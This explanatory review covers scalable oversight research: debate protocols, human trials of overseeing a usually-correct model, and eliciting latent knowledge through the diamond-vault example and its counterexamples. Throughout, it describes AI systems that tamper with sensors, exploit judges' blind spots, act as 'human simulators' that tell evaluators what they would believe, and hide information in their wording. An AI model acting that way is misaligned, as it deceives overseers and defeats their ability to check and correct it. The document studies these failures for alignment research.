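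This works only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. An argument that needs all 1,000 of its parts to be right is not stable. If the parts are independent and Bob lowers each probability from 100% to 99.9%, the probability of the conclusion falls to 37%. In a simplified case from the paper, Bob's estimates for an argument with $q$ parts are off by at most $1/q^2$, so with 1,000 parts the errors add up to no more than 0.1%. UK AISI cautions that researchers may be unable to prove that a protocol is stable. In its agenda, it describes prover-estimator debate as untested and suggests trying it with human participants.

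### Small questions without agreed answers

Anyone can check whether 91 is prime. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that some important questions can't be reduced to pieces that are so easy to check. They consider plans to have AI systems do alignment research and assess whether the next, more capable system is safe. Such an assessment might depend on how relevant an experiment on a specially trained model is to whether the new system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree even about this small question, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment.

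Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting such questions still helps as long as each piece is easier to judge than the original. They consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research. They object that existing protocols assume a single person can give a clear and correct judgement on every piece.

Combining the answers to small questions is also difficult. Suppose ten papers provide evidence that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI systems behave, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the probability is 10%. A judge could assess every paper correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues note that debate breaks a claim down into a deductive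 argument, and deductive arguments have no good way to represent uncertainties that depend on each other.

They also expect AI training to make the remaining errors harder to catch. When an AI is trained on research that human reviewers approve or reject, it learns to avoid the errors they notice, so the remaining errors are disproportionately ones they miss. The effect resembles Alice's choice of 91, though it doesn't require a dishonest debater.

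A 2024 post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues on combining human and AI judgement called humans "definitionally accurate" about human values. A reader objected that people's answers vary with context, and that their conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and how someone framed the arguments. Bridgers and colleagues replied that they meant only that an action can't be in line with human values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions. They added that people can be wrong about what their own values imply when they are short of time or lack the right expertise. This reply is reasonable, but it gives little support to a debate protocol that needs a busy rater's current judgement to be right.

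### People checking a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people can oversee an AI they know is right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They used difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI answered correctly 75% of the time.

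In Study 1, each of 192 online participants answered four questions, discussed them with the model and then answered again. Half first read arguments that the model had written for both answers, which resembles a one-round debate. In Study 2, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they saw the model's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions the model had written to guide their research. Another ten people did the research without AI.

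| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone, both studies | 75% |
| Study 1, before talking to the model | 55% |
| Study 1, after talking to the model | 69% |
| Study 1, after reading both arguments and talking to the model | 73% |
| Study 2, model's answer and online research | 74% |
| Study 2, model's answer, guided online research | 73% |
| Study 2, online research only | 73% |

No group in either study did better, on average, than someone who accepted everything the model said. Participants in Study 1 did significantly worse than that overall, with 71% accuracy. Offering half of them a bonus for useful questioning strategies made no significant difference.

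Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy either, but it helped when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters most. Recchia and colleagues found this benefit in an analysis they had not planned, so the result needs repeating. They also looked at 72 conversations in which the participant reached the right answer after the model had originally got it wrong. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer this time. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. A model that was consistently wrong, or lied competently, would give people fewer such clues.

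The guided research in Study 2 had no overall benefit. Among the first 67 participants, those given the model's research questions did slightly worse than those without them (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared among the other 39, who had revised instructions and earned $15 for each correct answer. The guidance may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of the model's research questions were likely to help. Scores varied widely among the ten people without AI. The best two got 90% and 88% right, more than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers.

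The most worrying result of Study 2 is that participants in both groups became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually comes with some true statements, and people may have become more confident each time they confirmed one. The researchers point out that a judge who guesses what the AI would say could be biased in the same way, so hiding the AI's answer would not always help.

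Participants in Study 1 used a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, although the paper in one place attributes the 75% accuracy to a June 2023 version of GPT-4, the model used in Study 2. Today's models would get many more of these questions right, so it would be even harder for participants to do better than they would by accepting the model's answers. The remaining mistakes would presumably be harder to spot, too.

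Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that skilful questioning helped. In the reanalysis, longer conversations were associated with worse answers to factual questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. There was no such relationship for reading comprehension questions.

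Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the factual questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose a person knows 20% of the answers and the model gets 75% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. The person then scores 20% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%, which beats the model without any ability to judge its arguments. If the model improves to 99%, the same strategy gives 99.2%, so the person adds only 0.2 percentage points. The message counts weaken the case that questioning the model was what helped, but they don't prove this explanation, since people probably also send more messages when a question is hard.

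### A newer trial of debate

The most recent human trial is more favourable to debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten scientific and technological topics. About half started with a false belief about their topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Participants chose between two more specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. A comparison group instead questioned a single AI that argued for an assigned answer, whether or not it was true.

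| Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Single AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements from debate on the same claim and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant, but the improvement on related claims was not. The debate group's gain looks larger than it is because the group began at 41.3% and could have reached about 50% by guessing again. At its final accuracy of 57.6%, the judge was still wrong in more than four cases out of ten. Confidence helped identify the better judgements. Of the 28% made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, three quarters were correct.

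Voting can correct systematic errors when judges make different ones. If three judges are each wrong about a different ten of the 1,000 numbers, Alice can't find a number on which two of them are wrong, so the majority is always right. In a 2026 paper on exploiting judges, which Carro and colleagues discuss, Voudouris and colleagues argue that juries could help for this reason, provided that their members don't share the same biases. In the trial, voting helped, but letting the human judges discuss their verdicts gave no further benefit.

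Debate worked less well when weaker AI judges replaced people. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but reduced that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Most other AI judges showed no significant change when the researchers had not first given them a false belief.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the trial measures average, not worst-case, performance. The researchers chose the claims and told each debater which one to defend, so no debater could look for a claim that the judge would get wrong. They also had not trained the debaters to win. The trial therefore shows that debate can correct some false beliefs, but not whether it would still do so against a debater who had practised on thousands of judges.

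### Skill ratings and human-AI teams

Another line of work models how good the judge is overall rather than what the judge gets wrong. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes both the overseer and the AI by Elo ratings, the skill ratings used in chess. These follow the Bradley-Terry model, with skill in place of value. On the usual scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins 91% of the time.

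*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports results from four games: debate, the party game Mafia, hiding a flaw in computer code, and a war game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ratings between the AI and the overseer, but every method became less successful as the AI grew stronger relative to the overseer. The results concern nested oversight, in which each trusted system supervises a somewhat stronger one. If every stage has to succeed and each does so 90% of the time, a five-stage process succeeds only 59% of the time.

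Researchers can use a rating to estimate how large a gap in ability an overseer can cope with, which they can't do with a theorem about a perfect judge. But the rating doesn't show which questions the overseer gets wrong. A judge who errs at random on 1% of numbers and a judge who is always wrong about the same ten would get the same rating from a test on random numbers, yet only the second loses to Alice every time. Recchia and colleagues add that the debate experiment didn't vary the difficulty of the questions. More capable judges did better, but they may have known more of the answers, which would not help them with questions beyond their knowledge.

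Research on human-AI teams treats the overseer as one of two partners with different strengths. Bridgers and colleagues describe two ways to combine them. In rater assistance, an AI points out possible flaws to the human rater or does part of the rating. In hybridization, the human and the AI judge each case separately, and a rule determines whose judgement to use, for instance the AI's only when it is confident. Hybridization avoids the bias that Recchia and colleagues found, as long as the human doesn't see or guess the AI's verdict, but it requires a good prediction of who is more likely to be right.

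Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that, on average, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the two partners alone. Teams tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and to gain when creating content. They did better than either partner when the human was stronger, and usually worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Overseeing very capable AI is a decision task in which the AI is stronger, which is the least promising combination. The average loss for teams was no longer clear in the studies from 2022 and 2023, so the pattern may not be permanent.

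The team model also leaves out conflict between the AI's goals and the human's. It treats the AI's errors as honest gaps in ability that a partner with different abilities can fill. But an AI aiming for a particular verdict could report high confidence in the cases where the human would have caught it. A rule that uses the AI's confidence to decide when to consult the human would then exclude the human from the cases where human judgement was most needed.

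## Eliciting latent knowledge from an AI when the human reasons in a Bayes net

Debate helps a judge only if one of the AIs brings up the fact that matters. Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) look for ways to make an AI report such facts. In their 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano and colleagues concluded that getting an AI to do this would remain a problem even if debate and amplification worked as well as anyone could hope.

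### A diamond on camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault with a diamond in it. The machinery that protects the vault from thieves is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates it. The core of the AI is a predictor, which takes the first part of a video from the vault's camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. The AI searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

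Some action sequences lead to a good video without protecting the diamond. For example, one sequence might corrupt the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after a thief has taken it. The search can find this sequence without any intention to deceive, because it selects for how the video looks. Extra cameras and a guard who visits the vault would help, but a capable enough AI might find actions that fool the cameras and fake the guard's report.

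The predictor must have taken the tampering into account to predict that the camera would go on showing a diamond. In this sense, its internal computation contains the information that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues want to add a reporter, a second output that uses this computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Training the reporter to answer honestly is difficult when nobody can check its answers.

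### What each reporter would answer

To make the problem precise, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. Each node of a net is a variable, and someone who observes a few of the nodes can compute probabilities for the rest.

Suppose the human's net gives a 10% chance that a thief takes the diamond and, independently, a 0.1% chance that someone tampers with the camera so that it always shows a diamond. Before watching the video, the human considers four cases:

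| Case | Probability | Camera shows |
|---|---|---|
| No theft, no tampering | 89.91% | Diamond |
| No theft, tampering | 0.09% | Diamond |
| Theft, no tampering | 9.99% | Empty pedestal |
| Theft, tampering | 0.01% | Diamond |

The human then sees the diamond on camera, which rules out the third case. The remaining cases have a total probability of 90.01%, and those with the diamond still there make up 90 percentage points of that. The human is therefore about 99.99% sure that the diamond is there.

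The predictor has a much larger net, which covers how the vault's computer works. It assigns a probability of 100% to the proposed actions corrupting the camera, and 99% to a thief then taking the diamond. The video will show a diamond whether or not a thief takes it, so the predictor's probability that the diamond is gone stays at 99%.

Christiano and colleagues hope to get a direct translator, which expresses the predictor's beliefs in the human's concepts. The predictor may have no node for the diamond's location and might instead record what is at every point in space. The translator would find the point where the diamond is, check whether that point is inside the vault, and fill in the human's node accordingly. In this case it would report a 1% chance that the diamond is in the vault.

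Training might instead produce a human simulator. This reporter takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, works out what the human would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer. It reports a 99.99% chance that the diamond is there.

The difference matters most when the system uses the answers to choose a plan. Suppose it can also bolt the doors, which has a 95% chance of keeping the diamond safe and leaves the camera alone.

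| Plan | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt the doors | 95% | 95% |
| Corrupt the camera | 1% | 99.99% |

With the translator, the system bolts the doors. With the simulator, it corrupts the camera, just as it would have done without a reporter.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites this distinction as a motivation for telling a model during training how reliable its evaluator is. Doing so improved answers in two small experiments with flawed feedback.

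### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues study the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker, though one researcher can play both roles. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a situation in which the proposal might fail, including how the predictor and the human reason. The builder then says what a good reporter would do in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. If the builder can show that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that training would not produce the bad reporter, the breaker has to find another counterexample. Otherwise the builder needs a new proposal.

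To win, the breaker needs a case where the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer to a simple question about the world, even though the AI understands the question and knows the right answer. A case where a thief has swapped a diamond for a fake qualifies, but one where someone has replaced the diamond's atoms one by one over many years does not, because people could disagree about whether it is the same diamond. The builder must train the honest system with only a little more computation than training the predictor alone would take, because developers would otherwise have a reason to skip it.

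A single plausible failure is enough to defeat a proposal, even if that failure is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. The game also saves time because researchers can reject an idea on paper faster than they could test it. However, a defeat on paper doesn't show how likely the method is to fail in practice. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that some method could meet the standard at perhaps 50%.

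### Why a Bayes net will do

The breaker only needs a human and a predictor that could exist. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls the Bayes net "just one test case" and says the centre's training strategies don't depend on it.

Christiano and colleagues expect a real predictor to be much messier, combining rules of thumb, deductions and methods nobody has thought of. They don't think this messiness would make a method work if it fails on Bayes nets. A messy predictor would probably still do something like Bayes-net inference some of the time, and they found similar counterexamples in the other simple cases they tried. It would also be odd for a method to get honest answers from a messy system but not from a tidy one, where it is much easier to say what an honest answer is. They allow that messiness could delay the failure, so that a method that fails at a billion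 parameters in the tidy case might not fail until a trillion in a real system.

This is a good defence of the Bayes net as a way to reject proposals. But the test case makes the builder's task easier by assuming that a correct translation from the predictor's net to the human's exists. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes learning this translation as the core difficulty. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say in general what the translation should be, or why there should be one. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because both correspond to the same reality, so one could translate from the predictor's net to reality and then to the human's net.

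In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) found an exact condition under which a translation must exist. Two reasoners make the same predictions about a pair of observations, and each uses a hidden variable to explain how the observations are connected. Once you know that variable's value, learning one observation doesn't help you predict the other. The first reasoner can be sure that her variable is a function of the second's, whatever the second's is, if and only if she could work out her variable's value from either observation alone. For example, two distant samples of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, which can be measured from either sample.

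Suppose the observations are recordings from two cameras in the vault, and the human's variable is whether the diamond is there. If nobody can fake the recordings, each one reveals the answer, so an AI that fully explains how they are connected must have the answer in its model. If a thief can fake both recordings, neither reveals the answer, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the AI's model contains it. The human and the AI also make different predictions about what a camera will show when someone corrupts it, which violates another condition of the theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a translation exists in the case ELK is about, though one may well exist.

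### Training on easy questions

The builder first proposes training the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does. It may tamper with the camera, but only in obvious ways, such as holding a photograph in front of the lens. The builder hopes that a reporter trained on these cases will still answer honestly when a stronger AI does things that nobody can follow.

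The breaker replies with the human simulator. In every training case the human knows what happened, so the human's beliefs are correct. The two reporters therefore give the same answers and get the same score, and nobody knows which one training would produce. If the human gets even one case wrong, the simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake.

Christiano and colleagues find the builder's hope plausible, because the predictor has already inferred what is going on and the most natural way to answer questions may be to translate that into words. The counterexample shows that the training data give no reason to expect success, but it does not mean that training on easy questions will fail.

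### Asking the person who did it

The next proposal gives the reporter some cases that would fool an observer. A trusted person operates the vault and tries to trick the people watching. The operator then supplies the correct answers, since they know, for example, whether they sabotaged a camera.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who checks three at random will miss it 97% of the time and conclude that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates such an observer would therefore get most of these cases wrong in training, while a direct translator would get them right.

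The breaker responds with a reporter that reasons with the human's net more thoroughly than any human does. It checks all 100 weaknesses and finds that the operator used number 9. The operator knew something the observer didn't, but the observer's net could represent it, and the observer would have understood an explanation. (Christiano and colleagues assume for simplicity that everyone has the same net.) Perfect inference in a realistic net would take far too much computation, so this reporter does the best inference it can. It sometimes fails to notice a trick, but only when the predictor has missed it too. A direct translator would also answer wrongly in those cases, so the two reporters again get the same score.

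Their answers differ when the AI tampers in a way that is missing from the human's net. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the computer's memory through a property of transistors that no human knows about. The thorough reporter checks all 100 known weaknesses and finds no sign of tampering. If the human's 0.1% chance of tampering was spread over those 100, it falls to zero, and the reporter gives a 100% chance that the diamond is there. The ordinary human simulator still gave a 1 in 9,000 chance that it was gone.

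Predicting what the operator would say would not help the reporter here, even though the operator is always right in training. A human operator could only have hit on this attack by accident, and would be as surprised by it as the observer. Christiano and colleagues add that the more likely explanation for such actions might be even worse, for example that someone has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions.

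The builder can respond by using AI systems to help people learn what they are missing. This enlarges the human's Bayes net, so the human no longer reasons in a fixed one.

### Penalising the human simulator

If the data can't separate the two reporters, the builder might still be able to tell them apart by how they work. A human simulator has to contain the human's whole net and do inference in it, while a direct translator only has to find the human's concepts in the predictor. The builder could therefore penalise reporters for being complicated or slow.

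Penalizing computation time works if the predictor is small. But the human's net stays the same size however large the predictor becomes, so the computation needed to simulate the human is limited, while the computation needed to translate may not be. If a predictor tracks ten trillion variables and most of them bear on where the diamond is, finding the diamond's location from those variables could take longer than working out what a person would think. This counterexample assumes that inference in the human's net is fairly easy. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether someone could devise questions that make it hard enough that translating would take less computation.

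Developers could also look for suspicious patterns across many answers. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault's defences work, which happens 1% of the time. Some action sequences repeatedly access one location in memory. For these sequences, the predictor correctly puts the chance of tampering at 49%, while the human still puts it at 1%. The diamond therefore looks safe in about half of these cases. When it looks safe, a human simulator treats tampering and a successful defence as about equally likely, and almost never reports both. Across all these cases, it gives each event a probability of 25% and gives both happening together less than 1%, although two unrelated events with those probabilities would coincide 6% of the time. A direct translator gives 49% for tampering, 1% for a successful defence and about 0.5% for both, as expected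 for unrelated events.

A penalty for the first pattern would favour the translator, but the breaker can then propose a simulator that adjusts its answers to remove the pattern. Christiano and colleagues think such a simulator could sometimes need little computation, but they describe their argument as far from watertight. The penalty also uses the human's probabilities to identify suspicious patterns. Some of these probabilities are wrong, so even an honest reporter might not get a perfect score.

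The contest drew 197 proposals, and the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main families with a counterexample to each. In one proposal, two situations look identical on camera, but the diamond is gone in only one of them. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a simulator could vary its answers by drawing them at random from the human's beliefs. In the vault, it would then report a theft about once in 9,000 cases, whether or not one had occurred.

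### Making the AI think with a human's mind

*ELK Proposal*, by alignment researcher Alex Turner, uses the human's net to help make predictions as well as to answer questions. The AI has to do part of its thinking inside a simulation of the person who labels the training data. Suppose the AI has 300 steps to predict the video. It thinks for 100 steps, then a component called the encoder writes the AI's conclusions into the simulated human's net. The simulated human thinks for 100 steps. A decoder translates the result back into the AI's own terms, and the AI uses the last 100 steps to finish its prediction. To answer a question, the encoder writes the AI's final conclusions into the human's net, and the reporter reads off the answer.

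Training adjusts every part except the simulated human, and rewards both good predictions and correct answers. Turner hopes that the simulated human can contribute useful thinking only if the encoder describes the situation well. The AI would then have to learn to translate into human concepts to predict, and could use the same translation to report. In the vault example, the encoder would write into the human's net that the diamond is almost certainly gone, and the reporter would only have to repeat it.

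Several obvious ways to cheat would make the AI less accurate. For example, an encoder that gives the simulated human only the predicted video wastes a third of the thinking time. An encoder could also translate honestly halfway through, then simulate the human's beliefs at the end, when questions are asked. Turner would prevent this by randomly varying when the human's net takes over and for how long, so that the encoder can't tell whether it is helping with a prediction or preparing an answer. The human's net would also run for a random time before the reporter reads it, in case the encoder plants an answer that the simulated human would abandon after thinking about it.

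Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, found a way to cheat that Turner accepts as a definite counterexample. The encoder could show the simulated human what extra, imaginary cameras would record. In training, these pictures would be accurate and about as useful for prediction as a real translation. But if a thief left a perfect glass copy on the pedestal, every imaginary camera would show a diamond. The simulated human would then conclude that the diamond is there, even though the predictor represents the object as glass.

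A reader of the proposal asked why the AI would explain anything when it could show the simulated human several video clips and ask which looked most realistic. Turner agreed that the AI would do this under the current design. Similar proposals in the contest rewarded a reporter for being useful to a second AI. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions where the human has no idea of the truth. *elk sub note taking in internal rollouts*, in which the AI has to find its own readable notes useful, also describes hidden information as its biggest flaw.

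Turner's scheme depends on the human model in a way that the earlier proposals did not. Its simulated human is part of the machine, and Turner assumes that it is a perfect copy of the person, though he thinks one could relax this assumption later. The breaker's Bayes net, by contrast, only has to be a possible model of the person. Turner doesn't need the person to be a Bayes net, as long as it makes sense to speak of the person thinking for a longer or shorter time.

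Even a perfect copy of the person would include their errors, and the copy may then predict better when the encoder misleads it. Suppose the human puts the chance of theft at 10% when it is really 1%. The simulated human would predict better if the encoder reported an extra lock that doesn't exist. The decoder could correct a consistent bias like this one afterwards, so the encoder wouldn't have to mislead the simulated human, but Turner isn't sure that this would always be enough. Perfect inference in the human's net might reduce such errors, but it would make the scheme less likely to carry over to real people, whose thinking may not fit neatly into a Bayes net.

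Turner gave a 90% chance that no simple version of the design escapes every counterexample. He also wondered whether the scheme would fail with a simulated human of very low intelligence. If it did, he would take that as a bad sign, because the scheme would be unlikely to just happen to start working reliably somewhere between that level and a clever person's.

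## Latent knowledge when the human deduces, learns or makes mistakes

The human in the vault example reasons with a Bayes net that never changes and, for most of the argument, labels every training case correctly. Real people also reason from rules, learn new things and make mistakes. When a reader of the 2021 report asked why anyone should model people as Bayes nets, one of its authors replied that they try each strategy on several simple kinds of human and predictor, including ones that deduce conclusions from axioms. The author said that essentially the same counterexamples had worked each time, for the same reasons.

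Christiano and colleagues mention in the report that an earlier draft covered deduction in propositional logic. They expect a direct translator to treat a predictor's deductions much like the predictor's probability updates. In both cases, the translator has to learn what the predictor's internal statements mean.

### A human who deduces

An invented example illustrates this. Suppose the human has two axioms:

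1. If the seal on the camera's case is unbroken, the camera works.
2. If the camera works, the diamond is there exactly when the camera shows it.

The human sees an unbroken seal and a diamond on camera. The first axiom implies that the camera works, and the second implies that the diamond is there.

A human simulator takes the two observations from the predictor and repeats this derivation. A direct translator uses the predictor's beliefs to work out whether each of the human's statements is true. In training, a weak AI operates the vault and can tamper with the camera only by breaking the seal, so the first axiom holds and the two reporters agree whenever the human can derive an answer. A stronger AI then corrupts the camera's memory without breaking the seal, and a thief takes the diamond.

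| Situation | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Seal unbroken, camera working, diamond on camera | There | There |
| Seal unbroken, memory corrupted, diamond stolen but still on camera | There | Gone |
| The same theft, but the human has a more cautious first axiom | Can't tell | Gone |

In the second row, the first axiom is false. The human is worse off than with a Bayes net, which left a 1 in 9,000 chance that the diamond was gone, because the deduction leaves no chance at all. The honest answer contradicts the axioms, so developers who rejected answers inconsistent with the human's beliefs would reject the direct translator and keep the simulator. A human who accepted the honest answer without giving up an axiom would hold contradictory beliefs, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Deduction alone doesn't determine which axiom to drop.

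In the third row, the first axiom applies only if a technician has checked the camera's memory, and nobody has. Without an axiom for this case, the human can't derive an answer, so the simulator doesn't give one either. A system that carries out a plan only if the reporter answers "there" would reject this one. It would also reject safe plans whenever nobody had checked the memory, but a missing axiom is less dangerous here than a false one.

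The round in which a trusted operator tries to fool an observer works the same way, with chains of reasoning in place of the camera's known weaknesses. With 20 facts to choose from at each of four steps, there are 160,000 possible chains. A reporter that searches them all can match the operator's labels in training, but it will miss a later attack that depends on a fact outside those 20.

Some of the proposed remedies are more sensitive to the change. The check for suspicious correlations relies on the human's probabilities, so it would need a new form for a human who only deduces. A penalty on computation time might work better, because finding a proof can take far longer than checking one. The penalty would favour the direct translator only if the training questions required long proofs and translation were faster than finding them.

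### A human who learns

So far the human's knowledge has been fixed. Christiano and colleagues next let AI assistants help the human discover new facts, run experiments and consider new hypotheses, which they call "doing science". They assume debate, amplification or a similar method has made these assistants honest. The human can then understand and correctly label tricks that were missing from the original net, so a reporter that reasons with that net gets those cases wrong.

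The breaker replies that people may need many more resources to learn through science what the predictor learned through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a neural network's parameters to reduce its errors. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does could take many more resources than training a more powerful future version of AlphaFold.

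Suppose training the predictor costs $10 million and teaching people everything it knows would cost $500 million. A developer willing to spend 10% extra on honesty has $1 million, or 0.2% of the cost of that teaching. The breaker's new reporter does the best possible inference in the best net that people could reach on that budget. It answers every training question correctly but fails to report an attack that relies on predictor knowledge people couldn't learn for $1 million.

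This counterexample depends on an unproved claim about how much computation learning requires. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it would fail if someone showed that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can. It also depends on their requirement that honesty should add little to the computation needed for training. When a reader asked whether the science strategy would solve the problem with unlimited computing power, one author guessed that it still wouldn't, at least not without a lot more work, but said the counterexamples become less obvious and "weirder".

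### When the best model has no diamonds in it

If gradient descent is more efficient than science, the human could use it too. A proposal called imitative generalization searches over changes to the human's Bayes net. For each change, a trained model predicts what the human, with AI help, would forecast after adopting it. The search picks the change that gives the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes the human finds implausible.

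The search rewards accurate forecasts of the video, but the human wants to know about the diamond. Suppose one change adds some facts about transistors and keeps the node for the diamond, and the resulting net forecasts 90% of videos correctly. Another change replaces the whole net with unfamiliar variables, and the result forecasts 99% correctly. Unless the penalty is large, the search picks the second. The human can then forecast videos very well but has no node to consult about the diamond. Alternatively, the new net might keep a node with the old label but a different meaning, which is worse if the human doesn't notice.

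Christiano and colleagues give a precise example of such a mismatch using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The imagined humans see only how many cells are alive in each large square, and they think in terms of objects. For example, they expect one type of object to move diagonally, from position (4, 10) at step 30 to (5, 11) at step 34. The predictor tracks individual cells and has no concept of these objects. An honest reporter would check the predicted grid for the matching pattern of five live cells, while a human simulator would infer the object from the cell counts. If the objects consisted of far more cells, a penalty on complexity would favour the simulator, because describing those patterns could take more information than describing how the humans reason.

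Sometimes the human's concept corresponds to nothing real. In another of their examples, people attribute flu to miasma, or bad air, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests at a party catch flu and fall ill, Christiano and colleagues want the AI to answer that miasma was present, because the word refers to whatever causes this pattern of illness. If a terrorist poisoned the guests instead, the AI should answer no. But they wouldn't count a wrong answer about miasma as a compelling counterexample, because the concept is too crude for the right answer to be clear.

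A human could also study an unfamiliar net. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the code of a simulation that we live in. We might need tens of thousands of years to discover its rules ourselves, but with the code we might recognise within a few years which parts correspond to familiar objects. However, it is difficult to describe how we would recognise the right correspondence. Training a reporter to find it could again produce a human simulator, so a human who learns this way returns to the original problem with a better predictive model.

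### An evaluator who makes learnable mistakes

In the arguments above, the human can label every training case correctly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* about what happens when an evaluator makes mistakes, either during training or only afterwards.

They represent the world as a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with extra nodes for decisions and rewards. An agent answers a question about some variable and receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's verdict, and 0 otherwise. An answer is honest if it gives the value the agent considers most likely. An agent is robustly capable if it receives the highest possible expected reward in every situation considered.

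The paper's first theorem concerns "learnable mistakes". The evaluator makes one if, given everything the agent can observe, the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Every robustly capable agent is then dishonest and is an evaluation simulator, meaning that it answers as the evaluator would.

Suppose the reporter can detect memory attacks and infer that the diamond is gone, but in 90% of these cases the evaluator wrongly believes that the diamond is safe. Answering "there" then gets an average reward of 0.9 and answering "gone" gets 0.1, so the best policy is to answer "there". If the evaluator missed only 40% of these attacks, answering "gone" would get 0.6, and the best policy would be to answer honestly.

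An evaluator that misses 40% of attacks on average can still reward false answers if the agent can tell when misses are likely. Suppose half of attacks happen at night, and the evaluator misses 80% of those but none during the day. An agent that knows the time gets the most reward by answering "there" after a night attack and "gone" after a daytime one. Purely random mistakes don't create this incentive as long as the truth remains the most likely verdict. But a reporter trained to predict the probability of each verdict could reduce its loss by copying even an error that occurs 40% of the time.

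### How many errors training can tolerate

According to the theorem, no honest agent can get the highest possible reward if there is even one learnable mistake. Christiano and colleagues are less worried about errors. They argue that if a training method favoured the honest reporter when the labels were perfect, it would also do so when they were nearly perfect.

These claims are compatible because real training doesn't have to find the policy with the highest reward. If memory attacks make up 1 in 1,000 training cases and the evaluator misses 90% of them, copying the evaluator raises the average reward by only 0.0008. A training method with a modest built-in preference for honest reporters could outweigh that. However, no method is known to have such a preference, which is why Christiano and colleagues consider bad labels the less fundamental problem.

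They also suggest ways to reduce the damage from bad labels. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that an alternative is better. An AI critic could point out how the person might be wrong, so that the person withholds judgement more often. Developers could also find the few labels that most influence the reporter's behaviour and recheck or discard them. The more labels the reporter needs, the more accurate they have to be. With a billion labels, avoiding every mistake would require an error rate of about one in a billion. If 10,000 were enough, a rate well below 1 in 10,000 might do.

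### Perfect feedback and the wrong reporter

Friedl and colleagues assume in their second theorem that the evaluator is always right in training but makes mistakes in some other situation. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce an evaluation simulator.

In one example, an engineer correctly labels pieces of code as working or faulty. A model trained on these labels could learn to report whether the code works or to predict the engineer's label. Both goals lead to the same answers throughout training, but they lead to different answers later, when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

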